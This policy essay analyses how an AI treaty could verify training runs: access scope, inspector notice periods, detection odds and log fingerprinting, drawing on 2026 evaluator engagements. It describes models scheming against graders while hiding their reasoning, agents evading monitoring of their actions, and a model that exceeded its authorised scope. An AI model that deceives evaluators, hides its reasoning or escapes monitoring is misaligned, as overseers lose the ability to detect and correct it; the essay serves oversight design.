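Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues for looking at training while it happens. Its concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) claims that testers can in principle catch scheming in the final checkpoint unless two conditions both hold. The model has to be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing visibly wrong while people are watching. Its reasoning also has to be so obscure that testers can't predict what it would do in other circumstances.

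Midway through post-training, a model might reason openly about deceiving its graders, then stop writing such thoughts down while still acting on them. An evaluator may miss this with access to only the finished model, but would have a chance of seeing it with the intermediate checkpoints. Apollo Research thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect midway, though it says it is very uncertain about this.

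A developer's repairs can also remove the signs of a problem. When engineers notice bad behaviour, they may fix the faulty grader and go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, or add training data meant to override it. Each repair can be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has in effect selected for a model that passes its checks, and that model may still have something wrong with it. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to review the record of these decisions along with the checkpoints and data.

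Some caution is warranted because Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself and so has an interest in the demand for them. It also says that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, which makes it hard to know what the right test would be. The argument is stronger for a cap on reinforcement learning, because it doesn't depend on scheming. Inspectors can't tell from a finished model how much computing went into it, so they need the records of the run.

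### Objections to wider coverage

Developers mainly object that post-training contains some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo Research accepts this and separates information that is valuable mainly in bulk, such as training data, from information that a person can pass on in a few sentences, such as an algorithmic trick. A developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and restrict how much leaves them. But an evaluator who has understood a trick can't forget it, and the usual protection is a secrecy agreement, which would do little to bind an inspector from a rival government.

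Apollo suggests some ways to begin that expose fewer of the developer's secrets. The developer could share only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply, or let the evaluator develop its methods on an old run whose secrets have lost much of their value. An old run would help a treaty inspectorate train its staff, but it would do little to show whether the host is currently keeping to a limit.

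Post-training also has no clear end. Engineers keep adjusting a model after its main reinforcement learning is over, and sometimes after its release. If the agreement gave inspectors access "until post-training ends", the host could declare the end whenever it liked. The agreement can avoid this by relying on events that leave a dated record. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes outside the company. Such reviews would be useful markers, but a host that controls the timetable can delay them. It is safer to tie access to a fact, such as the first day employees use the model for practical work.

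Companies can also object that internal use is hard to separate from ordinary work. Staff use models for so many tasks that an inspector with a right to see "internal use" might see most of the company's work, even though the treaty is about training. Charnock and colleagues point to a narrower approach, in which evaluators examine how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and samples of their activity. Developers also have to identify internal uses for their own purposes. OpenAI says that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which it couldn't do without knowing where they are.

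Covering more stages of development need not delay a release, because an evaluator can examine checkpoints while training continues. Tests of the final version, by contrast, delay the launch for as long as they last. Apollo makes this point about its own proposal, and it seems right for most inspections, though engineers would still spend some time answering questions.

### How far the nuclear protocol reaches

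The Additional Protocol addresses a similar worry about secrets by having states declare much more than inspectors may routinely visit. They declare the whole fuel cycle, including research that involves no nuclear material, but inspectors may visit a research laboratory only if there is a question or inconsistency to resolve. Such research matters because engineers can learn a great deal about building a centrifuge before they use any uranium.

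The closest equivalent in AI would be research that trains no frontier model, such as small experiments with new training methods or the design of reinforcement learning environments. An agreement limited to large runs would not cover this work, even though it may determine what the next large run can achieve. Negotiators could follow the nuclear pattern and ask for a general description of the research, with access only when a question arises. They would need to set a minimum size for reporting, because far more people can run a small AI experiment than can work on enrichment, and inspectors would receive more reports than they could review if every experiment had to be reported.

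Inspectors need the same stronger access to frontier models that the protocol gives them to declared nuclear sites. The scope clause should say that this includes access to the models' post-training, internal testing and internal deployment.

The protocol covers a state's nuclear activities continuously, so no event starts or ends its coverage of a particular piece of work. Inspectors can even visit a decommissioned facility to confirm that it is out of use. An AI agreement could let inspectors check that the host has stopped running an old model, but they could not confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

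### What the contracts of November 2026 cover

OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors are much narrower than the nuclear protocol, and they divide the work in different ways. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in what OpenAI calls its "largest reinforcement learning run to date". The terms that thezvi quotes let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two had also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope.

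Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations. It learns about the training mostly through these evaluations. A follow-up planned for 2027 would add information on how the results affect decisions to release a model.

Apollo Research is to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion (a model working covertly against its developer's intentions), that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims cover training, testing and internal use, so Apollo covers the most stages of the three. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that its access is limited to models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

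Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three areas of a developer's work. Evaluators would check whether the company's monitoring captures what its agents do and whether someone acts on the warnings. They would also test the restrictions on those agents and assess the alignment of models during training and in use. Charnock and colleagues chose these areas because all three are central to the risks of internal use, evaluators can make progress on them soon, and outsiders can't assess them properly through an ordinary interface.

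| Assessor or proposal | What the scope attaches to | Stages it reaches | What it would leave out in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first assessment | One chosen run | Reinforcement learning | Other runs; most internal use |
| Transluce, first assessment | OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Testing of trained models | Most of the training itself |
| Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | Training, testing and internal use | Models and periods not on the agreed list |
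| Charnock and colleagues | Safety practices and model alignment | Training, internal use and later deployment | A count of the computing used |

None of these scopes would be enough to verify the cap in the reference run. An assessor with METR's terms might have access to the right records, if OpenAI had chosen that run, but would be looking for bad behaviour rather than adding up chip-hours. An assessor with Apollo's terms would see none of the breach if the agreed period ended on day 119. These contracts were written for other purposes, so a treaty can't adopt their wording unchanged.

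Critics find the scopes too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access". thezvi objects that none of the four assessments, including one by the interpretability company Goodfire, checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A narrow scope can be a reasonable start, since a small team with one clear question may learn more than it would from a vague right to look at everything. But the developer has to agree to each extension. A treaty should use a rule to determine which models are covered, so that the host can't exclude an awkward one.

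### Testing a draft on hard cases

A first draft of such a rule might read as follows.

Coverage begins when the host developer starts training a model on which it plans to use more computing than the threshold. It includes pre-training, post-training, internal testing and internal deployment, at every site. It ends when the developer releases the model to the public.

The agreement should cover a training run during any pause and after it resumes. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. If the host of the reference run did the same on day 110, post-training would end on day 164, and a fixed 150-day access period would miss the last 14 days of training. The draft avoids that problem, but the host could still call the resumed job a new run and plan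 to keep it below the threshold. To prevent this, the draft needs an extra sentence: "A job that starts from a checkpoint continues the run that produced the checkpoint." Access is also needed during the pause because staff may still be using the model, and if the pause is itself a treaty obligation, inspectors will want to check that the chips are idle.

**A new model from an old checkpoint.** A year after the reference run, the developer takes the checkpoint from day 90 and gives it 60 days of different post-training. The result may be a much more capable model, but it has had no pre-training of its own, and the computing used for the new work may fall below the threshold. Under the added sentence, the model inherits its parent's coverage and computing total. The sentence also covers many small branches, since engineers often return to an earlier checkpoint to repair a fault. Inspectors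 can't follow all of these, so the host should log every branch and let inspectors choose which to examine.

Two gaps remain. A developer can train a new model on an old model's answers without loading any checkpoint, and a rule that counted this as descent might cover a large part of the industry. The host could declare such training without automatically extending coverage to the new model. Some checkpoints will also be older than the treaty, so states would have to list the important ones when it takes effect, much as the nuclear protocol requires an initial declaration.

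The 20,000 chips of the reference run could be split between four data centres, with 5,000 in each. If the agreement covered only facilities with more than 10,000 chips, the whole run would be exempt. The draft therefore covers the run at every site and adds up the computing. This rule doesn't help if one of the sites is in a country that has not joined, where the inspectorate has no right of entry. A treaty could forbid covered runs from using such sites, but enforcing that ban would again depend on knowing where the chips are.

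**Models the developer never releases.** OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A clause that covered only models planned for release would have stopped applying to it, and Charnock and colleagues give a similar reason for including models intended only for internal use. Under the draft, however, coverage of a withheld model would never end. It would be better to end coverage when the developer has stopped both training and using the model, and to resume it if either starts again. Inspectors would then have no reason to keep checking a model that is no longer being trained or used.

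Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and it can happen after release. Under the draft, coverage ends on day 180, so the developer could begin a large new round of reinforcement learning on day 181. Reopening coverage for every adjustment would be unreasonable, so the clause needs a minimum size. If post-training took 28.8 million chip-hours, a minimum of 5% would be 1.44 million, or three days on all 20,000 chips. Smaller jobs should count towards a running total, or the host could avoid inspection by dividing a large job into pieces. Most customers who fine-tune a model through the developer's service would fall below the same minimum. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can continue the training, and the party to inspect is whoever owns or rents those chips.

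## How much notice inspectors must give

Even under an agreement that covers every stage of development, inspectors may miss a breach if the host has time to remove the evidence before they arrive. The notice period starts when the inspectorate tells the host it wants access and ends at the earliest time its inspectors may arrive. The inspectors' journey, delays at the door and correspondence about a question before the visit can all give the host more time, so a strict notice period achieves little unless the agreement limits these as well.

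If the notice period ends when inspectors arrive at an airport rather than at the data centre, the host also has their travel time to prepare. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, part of a treaty that has not entered into force, limits this extra time by requiring each state to choose its points of entry so that inspectors can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. If an AI treaty had the same travel limit and required 24 hours' notice of arrival at the airport, the host could have 48 hours to prepare.

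Entry time is the delay between inspectors' arrival at the gate and their access to what they came to see. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) gives nuclear operators two hours to admit inspectors who arrive unannounced, so even a visit without notice can leave the host some time.

Giving the state a chance to answer a question or explain an inconsistency before a visit also warns it that inspectors may come. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) tells operators that they might expect a request for access at two hours' notice if they have recently received such a question. For an AI developer, the question could also reveal which files the inspectors suspect. An AI agreement should therefore require the host to preserve the relevant records from the moment it receives the question.

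Longer notice from inspectors helps the host prepare for a visit. The host must also give notice when a training run is about to start, change or stop, and giving it earlier helps the inspectors choose when to come.

### The rules in Article 4

Article 4 of the Model Additional Protocol generally requires at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum falls to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for any place on a site where inspectors are already checking a facility's design or carrying out a routine or ad hoc inspection. Ad hoc inspections mainly check a state's first report of its nuclear material, or material crossing its borders. Inspectors must always give notice in writing, with reasons.

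The text doesn't define "exceptional circumstances". Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the negotiating record that the IAEA alone decides when they exist. Japan accepted the wording on the understanding that it meant something like a "hot pursuit". The IAEA's secretariat thought this too dramatic and also wanted the wording to cover cases where an inspector sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. The 2014 guide gives the example of a shipment that would leave before the two hours were up.

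Inspectors may enter only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may escort them. *Verification*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on IAEA visits to check a plant's design, similarly provides for visits during normal working hours, escorts who may not delay the inspectors, and at least three days' notice to the plant.

The working-hours rule can stretch 24 hours' notice to 64 hours if inspectors give it at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the site reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday. The IAEA describes a related problem at a closed nuclear power plant, where a notice arrived near the end of the working day and the staff had already gone home. The IAEA and the state agreed to send future notices to such places earlier in the day. A training cluster runs all night and needs somebody on call for failures, so an AI agreement could reasonably count every hour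 the cluster operates as a working hour.

The secretariat originally wanted no notice for other buildings on a site inspectors were already visiting. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed 24 hours everywhere. Algeria then asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. Late in the talks, Syria and Saudi Arabia argued for 48 or even 72 hours, because procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment differ between countries. The chairman refused to reopen the 24-hour rule because the older safeguards agreements already contained it for some inspections.

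### Why two hours is enough only for inspectors already there

The secretariat defended short notice with the example of an inspector in a control room who asks what is behind a door. Making that inspector wait 24 hours would be unreasonable, though staff might need some time to open a neighbouring building they rarely use. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in field trials, when inspectors already on site asked to enter other places there, they got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

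This speed was possible because the inspectors were already on the site. An inspector in Vienna could not reach a plant in Japan in two hours, even if the protocol allowed such short notice.

This arrangement has a weakness, because the inspection that brings inspectors to the site may have been announced a week earlier, giving the host time to clear other buildings there as well. An unannounced inspection avoids this problem. Neither the protocol nor the negotiating record settles how much notice the IAEA must give for other buildings on the site during one, but Rosenthal and colleagues think the two-hour rule could apply.

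An AI agreement would have to define what counts as one site. Suppose the host splits the reference run between four data centres. Under the nuclear wording, an inspector working at one centre could enter its other rooms at two hours' notice but would have to give 24 hours' notice for the other three centres. Engineers could move files between the centres in minutes. The agreement could treat all places used for a run as one site, but the two-hour rule would then work only if the inspectorate had people near each of them.

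### Notice in other inspection agreements

INFCIRC/153, the model for the older nuclear safeguards agreements, requires the IAEA to give a week's notice of most routine inspections, but only 24 hours' notice if a plant other than a reactor holds plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%. It also allows some routine inspections with no notice.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection. The host must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry. The two sides may then negotiate over the site's boundary, and the host can take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to admit it to the site. With the minimum notice, up to five days can therefore pass between notice and access. The convention partly offsets this delay by requiring the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site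 within 12 hours after the team reaches the country.

New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that ran until February 2026, required at least 32 hours' notice before inspectors reached the point of entry. Inspectors named the base they would inspect only after they arrived, so the host did not know which base to prepare during those 32 hours. Once they had named it, the host had to restrict the movement of weapons there.

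| Agreement and type of visit | Minimum notice | Other terms that affect the host's time |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, most routine inspections and design checks | One week | Routine inspections may be unannounced |
| INFCIRC/153, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, except at reactors | 24 hours | The same |
| INFCIRC/153, special inspection | As promptly as possible | State and IAEA consult first |
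| Additional Protocol, in general | 24 hours | Regular working hours |
| Additional Protocol, site where inspectors are working | Two hours, exceptionally less | Regular working hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country | Up to 108 hours from arrival to access |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | Inspectors name the base after arrival |

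An AI agreement could borrow from both of the last two treaties. Inspectors could wait until they land to name the data centre, although this would help little in a country with only one large cluster, or where engineers can delete files at every site from one desk. The agreement could also require a record of all data leaving the cluster from the moment notice arrives, equivalent to the record of vehicles. This might show that 10 terabytes went to another city overnight, but it would not show whether any files had been deleted.

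### A test for the notice period

A notice period is short enough if

notice + entry time < time needed to remove the evidence.

If inspectors give 24 hours' notice and then wait two hours at the door, the host has 26 hours to remove evidence. Evidence that takes three days to remove will still be there, but a file that an engineer can delete in ten minutes may be gone. Removal time includes the time to create any replacement the host needs to hide the deletion, which can take much longer than the deletion itself.

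The host can start preparing as soon as it learns of the visit, which may be before the official notice. A visa application or a hotel booking could reveal it. Staff can also warn each other once an inspector is inside. At nuclear power reactors, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* requires the operator to ensure that its employees don't announce an authorised federal inspector's arrival to others at the plant unless the inspector asks them to.

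National procedures can delay inspectors' entry. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, duration and frequency of complementary access*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security passes the IAEA's request to the site's owner. If the owner does not consent within four hours, the bureau seeks a warrant. If the bureau takes two hours to deliver the notice and the owner has not consented after another four, 18 of the original 24 hours remain. A judge who then took 30 hours to issue the warrant would delay the inspectors by 12 hours.

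### Day 110 of the reference run

On day 110, the model in the reference run is 20 days into post-training, and staff have been using it for ten days. The following figures are invented to show how the test works. The 20,000 chips are in 2,500 servers of eight chips each. The host has 20 two-person teams, and each team takes half an hour to remove a server. The host also has 30 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each and a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second.

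| Evidence | Two hours | 24 hours | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Host removes 640 (3%) | Host removes 7,680 (38%) | Host removes all |
| Running job | Host stops it | Host stops it | Host stops it |
| Stored checkpoints | Host can delete all, after copying nine elsewhere | Host can copy and delete all | Host can copy and delete all |
| Logs | Host can delete them but would struggle to forge consistent ones | Host might forge some | Host could probably forge most |

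Chips are the easiest evidence to protect. The host would need 62.5 hours of continuous work to empty the cluster, so inspectors who give 24 hours' notice could catch an attempt to hide all of it. But 24 hours is too long if the host has only 5,000 undeclared chips to hide, because the 20 pairs could remove those in under 16 hours. Removing them would still leave empty racks and require lorries, which witnesses might see or satellites might photograph.

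An engineer can stop a job within minutes and restart it from a checkpoint after the inspectors leave, with little loss to the host. Under all three notice periods, a host that wanted to hide the job could stop it before the inspectors arrived.

Checkpoints are almost as easy to remove. Each takes about 13 minutes to copy, and all 30 take less than seven hours. A host that doesn't need them can delete them instead.

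The effect of notice on logs is harder to judge. Inspectors would ask about a missing day, so a careful cheat would replace the true log with a false one. The false log would have to agree with the records of the job scheduler, storage system, network and electricity supply. Two hours is very little time for this, but a capable team with a week and control of all these systems could probably do it.

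Seven days' notice therefore protects none of the four kinds of evidence. Two hours' notice protects chips and, to some extent, logs, but no practical notice period protects a running job or a checkpoint by itself.

### The host's case for longer notice

Hosts have honest reasons to want more time. Before a visit, staff may need to find out which rooms and screens would expose trade secrets or military information. Under the US rules on complementary access, the government offers a team to help a site prepare, including by identifying technology under military export controls, but the team may have limited availability when the notice is only 24 hours.

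Safety and staffing can also take time to arrange. Visitors to a data centre need protection from high-voltage equipment, and escorts have to know the site well enough to answer questions. During the protocol's negotiation, Argentina pointed out that gaining access to private property could take more than a day. Another company may also control part of the site. This can happen at large nuclear facilities and would probably be common in rented data centres.

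A host developer can do most of the preparation for an inspection before it receives notice. According to the IAEA, one operator has inspectors fill in a form that covers their equipment, training and shoe size, and some facilities issue badges that stay valid for as long as an inspector holds the post. States have also held mock visits to practise opening every building, including those that outside companies control. A host developer could train backup escorts and mark sensitive rooms on a floor plan when it first declares a run. It would then have a much weaker case for several days' notice before each visit.

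Longer notice is reasonable where it does little harm. The IAEA's guide describes a uranium mine that inspectors reach by chartered aircraft and four-wheel-drive vehicle, typically with more than 24 hours' notice. The extra time does little harm because the host can't move the mine before they arrive. An AI agreement could likewise allow several days' notice before inspectors count chips at a remote data centre, provided that they could detect any removals. It could keep much shorter notice for visits to the people and machines carrying out the training run.

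Hosts may prefer some visits without notice. According to the guide, unannounced inspections can reduce the number of routine inspections and their effect on a plant's operations. In one case, inspectors had to be present throughout every transfer of spent reactor fuel to dry storage. The IAEA replaced this requirement with surveillance, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections, so the operator no longer had to wait for inspectors before moving fuel.

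### Records fixed in advance

If a host asks for longer notice, the better response is to make the evidence harder to remove. At some nuclear plants, operators send the IAEA time-stamped, digitally signed declarations through an electronic mailbox in near real time. The IAEA then inspects at random times, typically with less than 24 or 48 hours' notice. The operator must hold the declared material for an agreed period, normally one to three working days, so that inspectors have time to check it.

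A host developer could do much the same with files. Each time the training software saved a checkpoint or closed an hourly log, it would send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the file, which the host would have to keep for 30 days. If inspectors gave notice on day 110 and arrived a week later, they could still ask for anything saved since day 87, which includes the end of pre-training. A changed file would no longer match its fingerprint, and a missing one would be a breach. The test becomes much easier to pass, because notice and entry time only have to be shorter than the retention period.

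The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, so the host discloses few secrets before an inspection. Storing 30 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each takes 300 terabytes, a modest amount for a company with 20,000 advanced chips.

This method shows later changes to a record, but not whether the record was true when the host made it. A developer could write false logs from the start or run a job without logging it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that data centre inspectors will probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorised training. Without such chips, inspectors would have to compare the host's logs with independent measurements such as electricity use. Short notice would still help, because a host with two hours to hide an unlogged job is more likely to make a mistake than one with a week.

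### What the host must announce

Inspectors can't choose a good day to visit unless they know that a run has begun. Both the protocol's yearly updates and the more frequent reports on nuclear material would come too late. According to IAEA guidance on safeguards agreements, a state must report changes in its nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occur. If the reference run began on 1 January of a non-leap year, the overrun on reinforcement learning would last from 30 April to 10 May. Under the same rule, the host could report the May portion as late as 30 June, which is day 181, the day after public release.

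The mailbox is a better template, since operators also use it to report last-minute schedule changes. An AI agreement could require the host to announce a covered run 14 days before it starts, with its planned size, sites and approximate dates. The host would give less notice, perhaps three days, before post-training and internal deployment begin. It can't predict a hardware failure or an emergency pause, so it would report those within 24 hours, along with any restart, new branch or move to another data centre.

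Developers' plans change often, so the agreement should let the host revise a date without penalty before the event. It should be stricter about a run that starts unannounced, because the inspectorate would have received no fingerprints from the run's first days and could not recover that evidence by arriving quickly later.

The host should also announce when a run stops, because inspectors may want to check that the chips are idle or find out what they will be used for next. Engineers often clear old files at the end of a project, so the 30-day retention period should continue after the last job ends. If the inspectorate raises a question, the period should last until the two sides have settled it.

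## Continuous or periodic presence during a run of several months

Short notice is of little use if visits are so rare that a breach can begin and end between them. The agreement therefore has to specify how often inspectors visit, who picks the days, and whether any inspector stays for the whole run.

Under continuous presence, at least one resident inspector works at the site throughout the run. Scheduled visits take place on dates the host knows in advance. For random visits, the inspectorate picks the dates at random and doesn't tell the host until it gives notice. A challenge inspection takes place when another party suspects a breach, so it has no timetable. Charnock and colleagues also discuss visits triggered by an agreed event, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's capability. These visits depend on the developer to report the event, since outsiders often can't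 see it.

A resident team that works 40 hours a week is on site for 24% of the 168 hours the cluster runs. Keeping one person on duty around the clock would take at least 4.2 inspectors (168 ÷ 40), before allowing for holidays and illness. Cameras, electricity meters and job logs can cover the other hours with far fewer people, but somebody has to review the results, and an engineer has to explain anything odd in them. The agreement should have separate clauses for instruments and for people, because a host may accept one and refuse the other.

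### The odds of catching a ten-day breach

Suppose that a run lasts N days, that the host is in breach on d of them, and that inspectors make one-day visits on k days drawn at random. They can choose their k days in C(N, k) ways, where C stands for the number of combinations. In C(N − d, k) of these, every visit falls on a day without a breach. The chance that at least one visit catches the breach is therefore

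1 − C(N − d, k) / C(N, k).

The reference run has 150 training days, and the host exceeds the cap on reinforcement learning for ten of them. With six visits, the chance of missing the breach is 140/150 × 139/149 × 138/148 × 137/147 × 136/146 × 135/145, or about 66%, so inspectors catch it about 34% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, they need 30 visits, or one day in five.

| Random one-day visits in 150 days | One-day breach | Ten-day breach | 30-day breach | Ten-day breach with records kept for 30 more days |
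|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 20% | 27% |
| 6 | 4% | 34% | 74% | 85% |
| 12 | 8% | 58% | 94% | 98% |
| 30 | 20% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Short breaches are very hard to catch with periodic visits. The chance that k visits catch a one-day breach is k/150, so inspectors would need 135 visits to reach 90%, and at that point they might as well be present continuously.

The formula assumes that an inspector who is on site during a breach always recognises it. If inspectors recognised it only half the time, the chance of detection with six visits would fall from 34% to about 19%. The formula also assumes that the whole run is in one place. If the breach occurred at just one of four data centres and each visit covered one centre at random, the chance would be about 10%.

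The most doubtful assumption is that the host can't react. An engineer can stop a job within minutes, so two hours' notice would bring the chance of seeing the job itself close to zero. The first three breach columns therefore apply only to unannounced visits. No number of announced visits can match a resident's chance of seeing the job.

Inspectors can improve their odds of catching a breach by timing their visits. A cap on reinforcement learning matters mainly in post-training, which takes 60 of the 150 days. Six random visits within those 60 days catch a ten-day breach about 68% of the time, and 12 are enough for 90%. But a host that knew this could start the reinforcement learning early and call it pre-training, so the inspectorate should keep a few visits for the first 90 days.

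### Why the host should not know how many visits are left

Six scheduled visits could have no chance of catching a ten-day breach. If inspectors came every 25 days, the host could fit the breach into the 24 days between visits.

A fixed quota of random visits has a similar weakness. After the sixth and last visit, the host knows that no more inspectors are coming. On average, 20.6 days of the run remain at that point (144 ÷ 7). A host could wait for the last visit and cheat only if at least ten days remained, which would be the case in about 66% of runs. It would get away with cheating no more often than a host that cheated on random dates, but it would never risk being caught.

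The inspectorate can avoid this by making a separate draw each morning with a 4% chance of a visit. It would still make six visits on average and would catch a ten-day breach about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96¹⁰), but the host would never know that it was safe from a visit. The inspectorate's workload would vary, with some runs receiving ten visits and others two. The host would probably want an upper limit, which could be high enough that the inspectorate seldom reaches it.

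Whether a 34% chance of being caught deters a host depends on the penalty. A state that expected to lose access to imported chips might not take that risk, but one that expected a long argument in a committee probably would, especially if a single breach gave it a lasting lead. However, if the host cheated for ten days in each of three successive runs, inspectors would catch it at least once about 72% of the time.

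### When the breach leaves a record

Inspectors need far fewer visits when the host has to keep its logs. If the host keeps each day's log for 30 days, inspectors can discover a ten-day breach on any of 40 days instead of ten. They then have about an 85% chance of catching it with six visits, and eight visits are enough for 90%. If the breach leaves no trace, reaching 90% takes 30 visits. In the reference run, the breach starts so late that only 31 of those 40 days fall within training. Six visits would then give about a 76% chance of catching it, unless inspectors kept visiting after day 150.

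If the record is permanent, inspectors can detect a breach in a single visit at any time afterward, provided they read the right part of the record. Resident inspectors would then hardly be needed for detection.

Inspectors might still need to visit during the run to discover an overrun in time. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give "early" and "reliable" warning. They consider a warning early if it comes before the state that broke the agreement has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable if detection is very likely. A permanent log and one visit on day 150 would reliably reveal the overrun, but the host would already have the model. An inspector who discovered the overrun on day 122 could ask the host to stop.

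Sampling the logs can provide much of both. At the end of each week, inspectors would pick one of the past seven days at random and examine every job that ran on it. A ten-day breach always overlaps at least two weeks. If it covers all of one week, they are certain to catch it. The best case for the host is a breach that covers five days in each of two weeks, which inspectors would miss with a probability of only 2/7 × 2/7, or 8%. Averaged over all starting days, inspectors would catch the breach about 97% of the time by examining only 21 or 22 days of logs. They would usually know within two weeks of its start. The host can't adjust to the draw, because it happens after the work is done.

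Sampling can't reveal a job that the host never logged. Inspectors on site are useful mainly because they can look for such jobs by comparing the logs with the machines and electricity meters on days the host did not expect. Resident inspectors would do this best, but inspectors who visit at random times could do some of it.

### How long outsiders stayed in 2026

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually had days or weeks with a model and did not work inside the company. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the figures from the companies' and evaluators' own reports. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

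For the first embedded assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August that year, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was shorter still. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site at OpenAI. The company then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues say the extra visits let the investigators clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. A strict two-day limit would presumably have left those weaknesses in place.

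OpenAI's November agreements allow longer stays. According to thezvi, Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, in two stages with a report on each. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to ITPro, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs, and OpenAI expects more embedded engagements in the longer term.

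Six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware and office space since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The contract doesn't appear to have a published end date. Amodei originally committed to "ongoing access" for an embedded team, so Anthropic seems to intend a standing arrangement, though it could presumably end it.

| Engagement in 2026 | Outsiders on site | Length | Share of a 150-day training run |
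|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 | Three weeks | 14% |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring review | 2 | 22 days | 15% |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | 3 | Six days over three visits | 4% |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | "Ongoing access" pledged | Possibly all |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | Four months | About 80% |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks | 28% |

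The percentages in the table give only a sense of scale, because most of these teams did not come to follow one particular run. Even Apollo's four months would leave about 30 days of the reference run uncovered.

Even in short stays, METR's one employee discovered several vulnerabilities at Anthropic that the company had not known about, and the pair at OpenAI found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A small team can find real faults in three weeks, but would find it much harder to show that there are no others. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this objection to the METR arrangement in Global Security Mag. He argues that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of material an employee can see, and that whatever they didn't reach would go unreviewed. Krell's company sells security services, but his point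 about volume fits what happened at OpenAI. The Hugging Face investigators had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The monitoring review shows another limit of a short stay. CNA reports that the researchers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An evaluator still there in September could have tested them by repeating the attacks.

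Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI gives its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. In a voluntary programme, this may reflect the different questions the assessors are asking. In a treaty it would matter a great deal, because if each host could set the length of a stay, two states under the same cap could face quite different inspections.

### The case for a continuous assessment

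Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of stay. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but the parties must choose it before the evaluators understand the systems. A deadline may also discourage evaluators from following up something unexpected. A flexible assessment lasts until the evaluators have completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, possibly with a maximum length. This leaves more time for difficult questions, but the two sides can disagree about when the work is finished.

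The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Its main argument is that a developer's systems change too quickly for conclusions about them to stay valid. New models go into internal use, staff give agents more tools, and engineers rewrite the monitors. Evaluators who stay can follow these changes, respond to an incident without negotiating a new contract, and check whether repairs work. They also have to learn the company's systems only once. Where there are too few evaluators for this, the paper accepts periodic reviews of flexible length only as an interim measure, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

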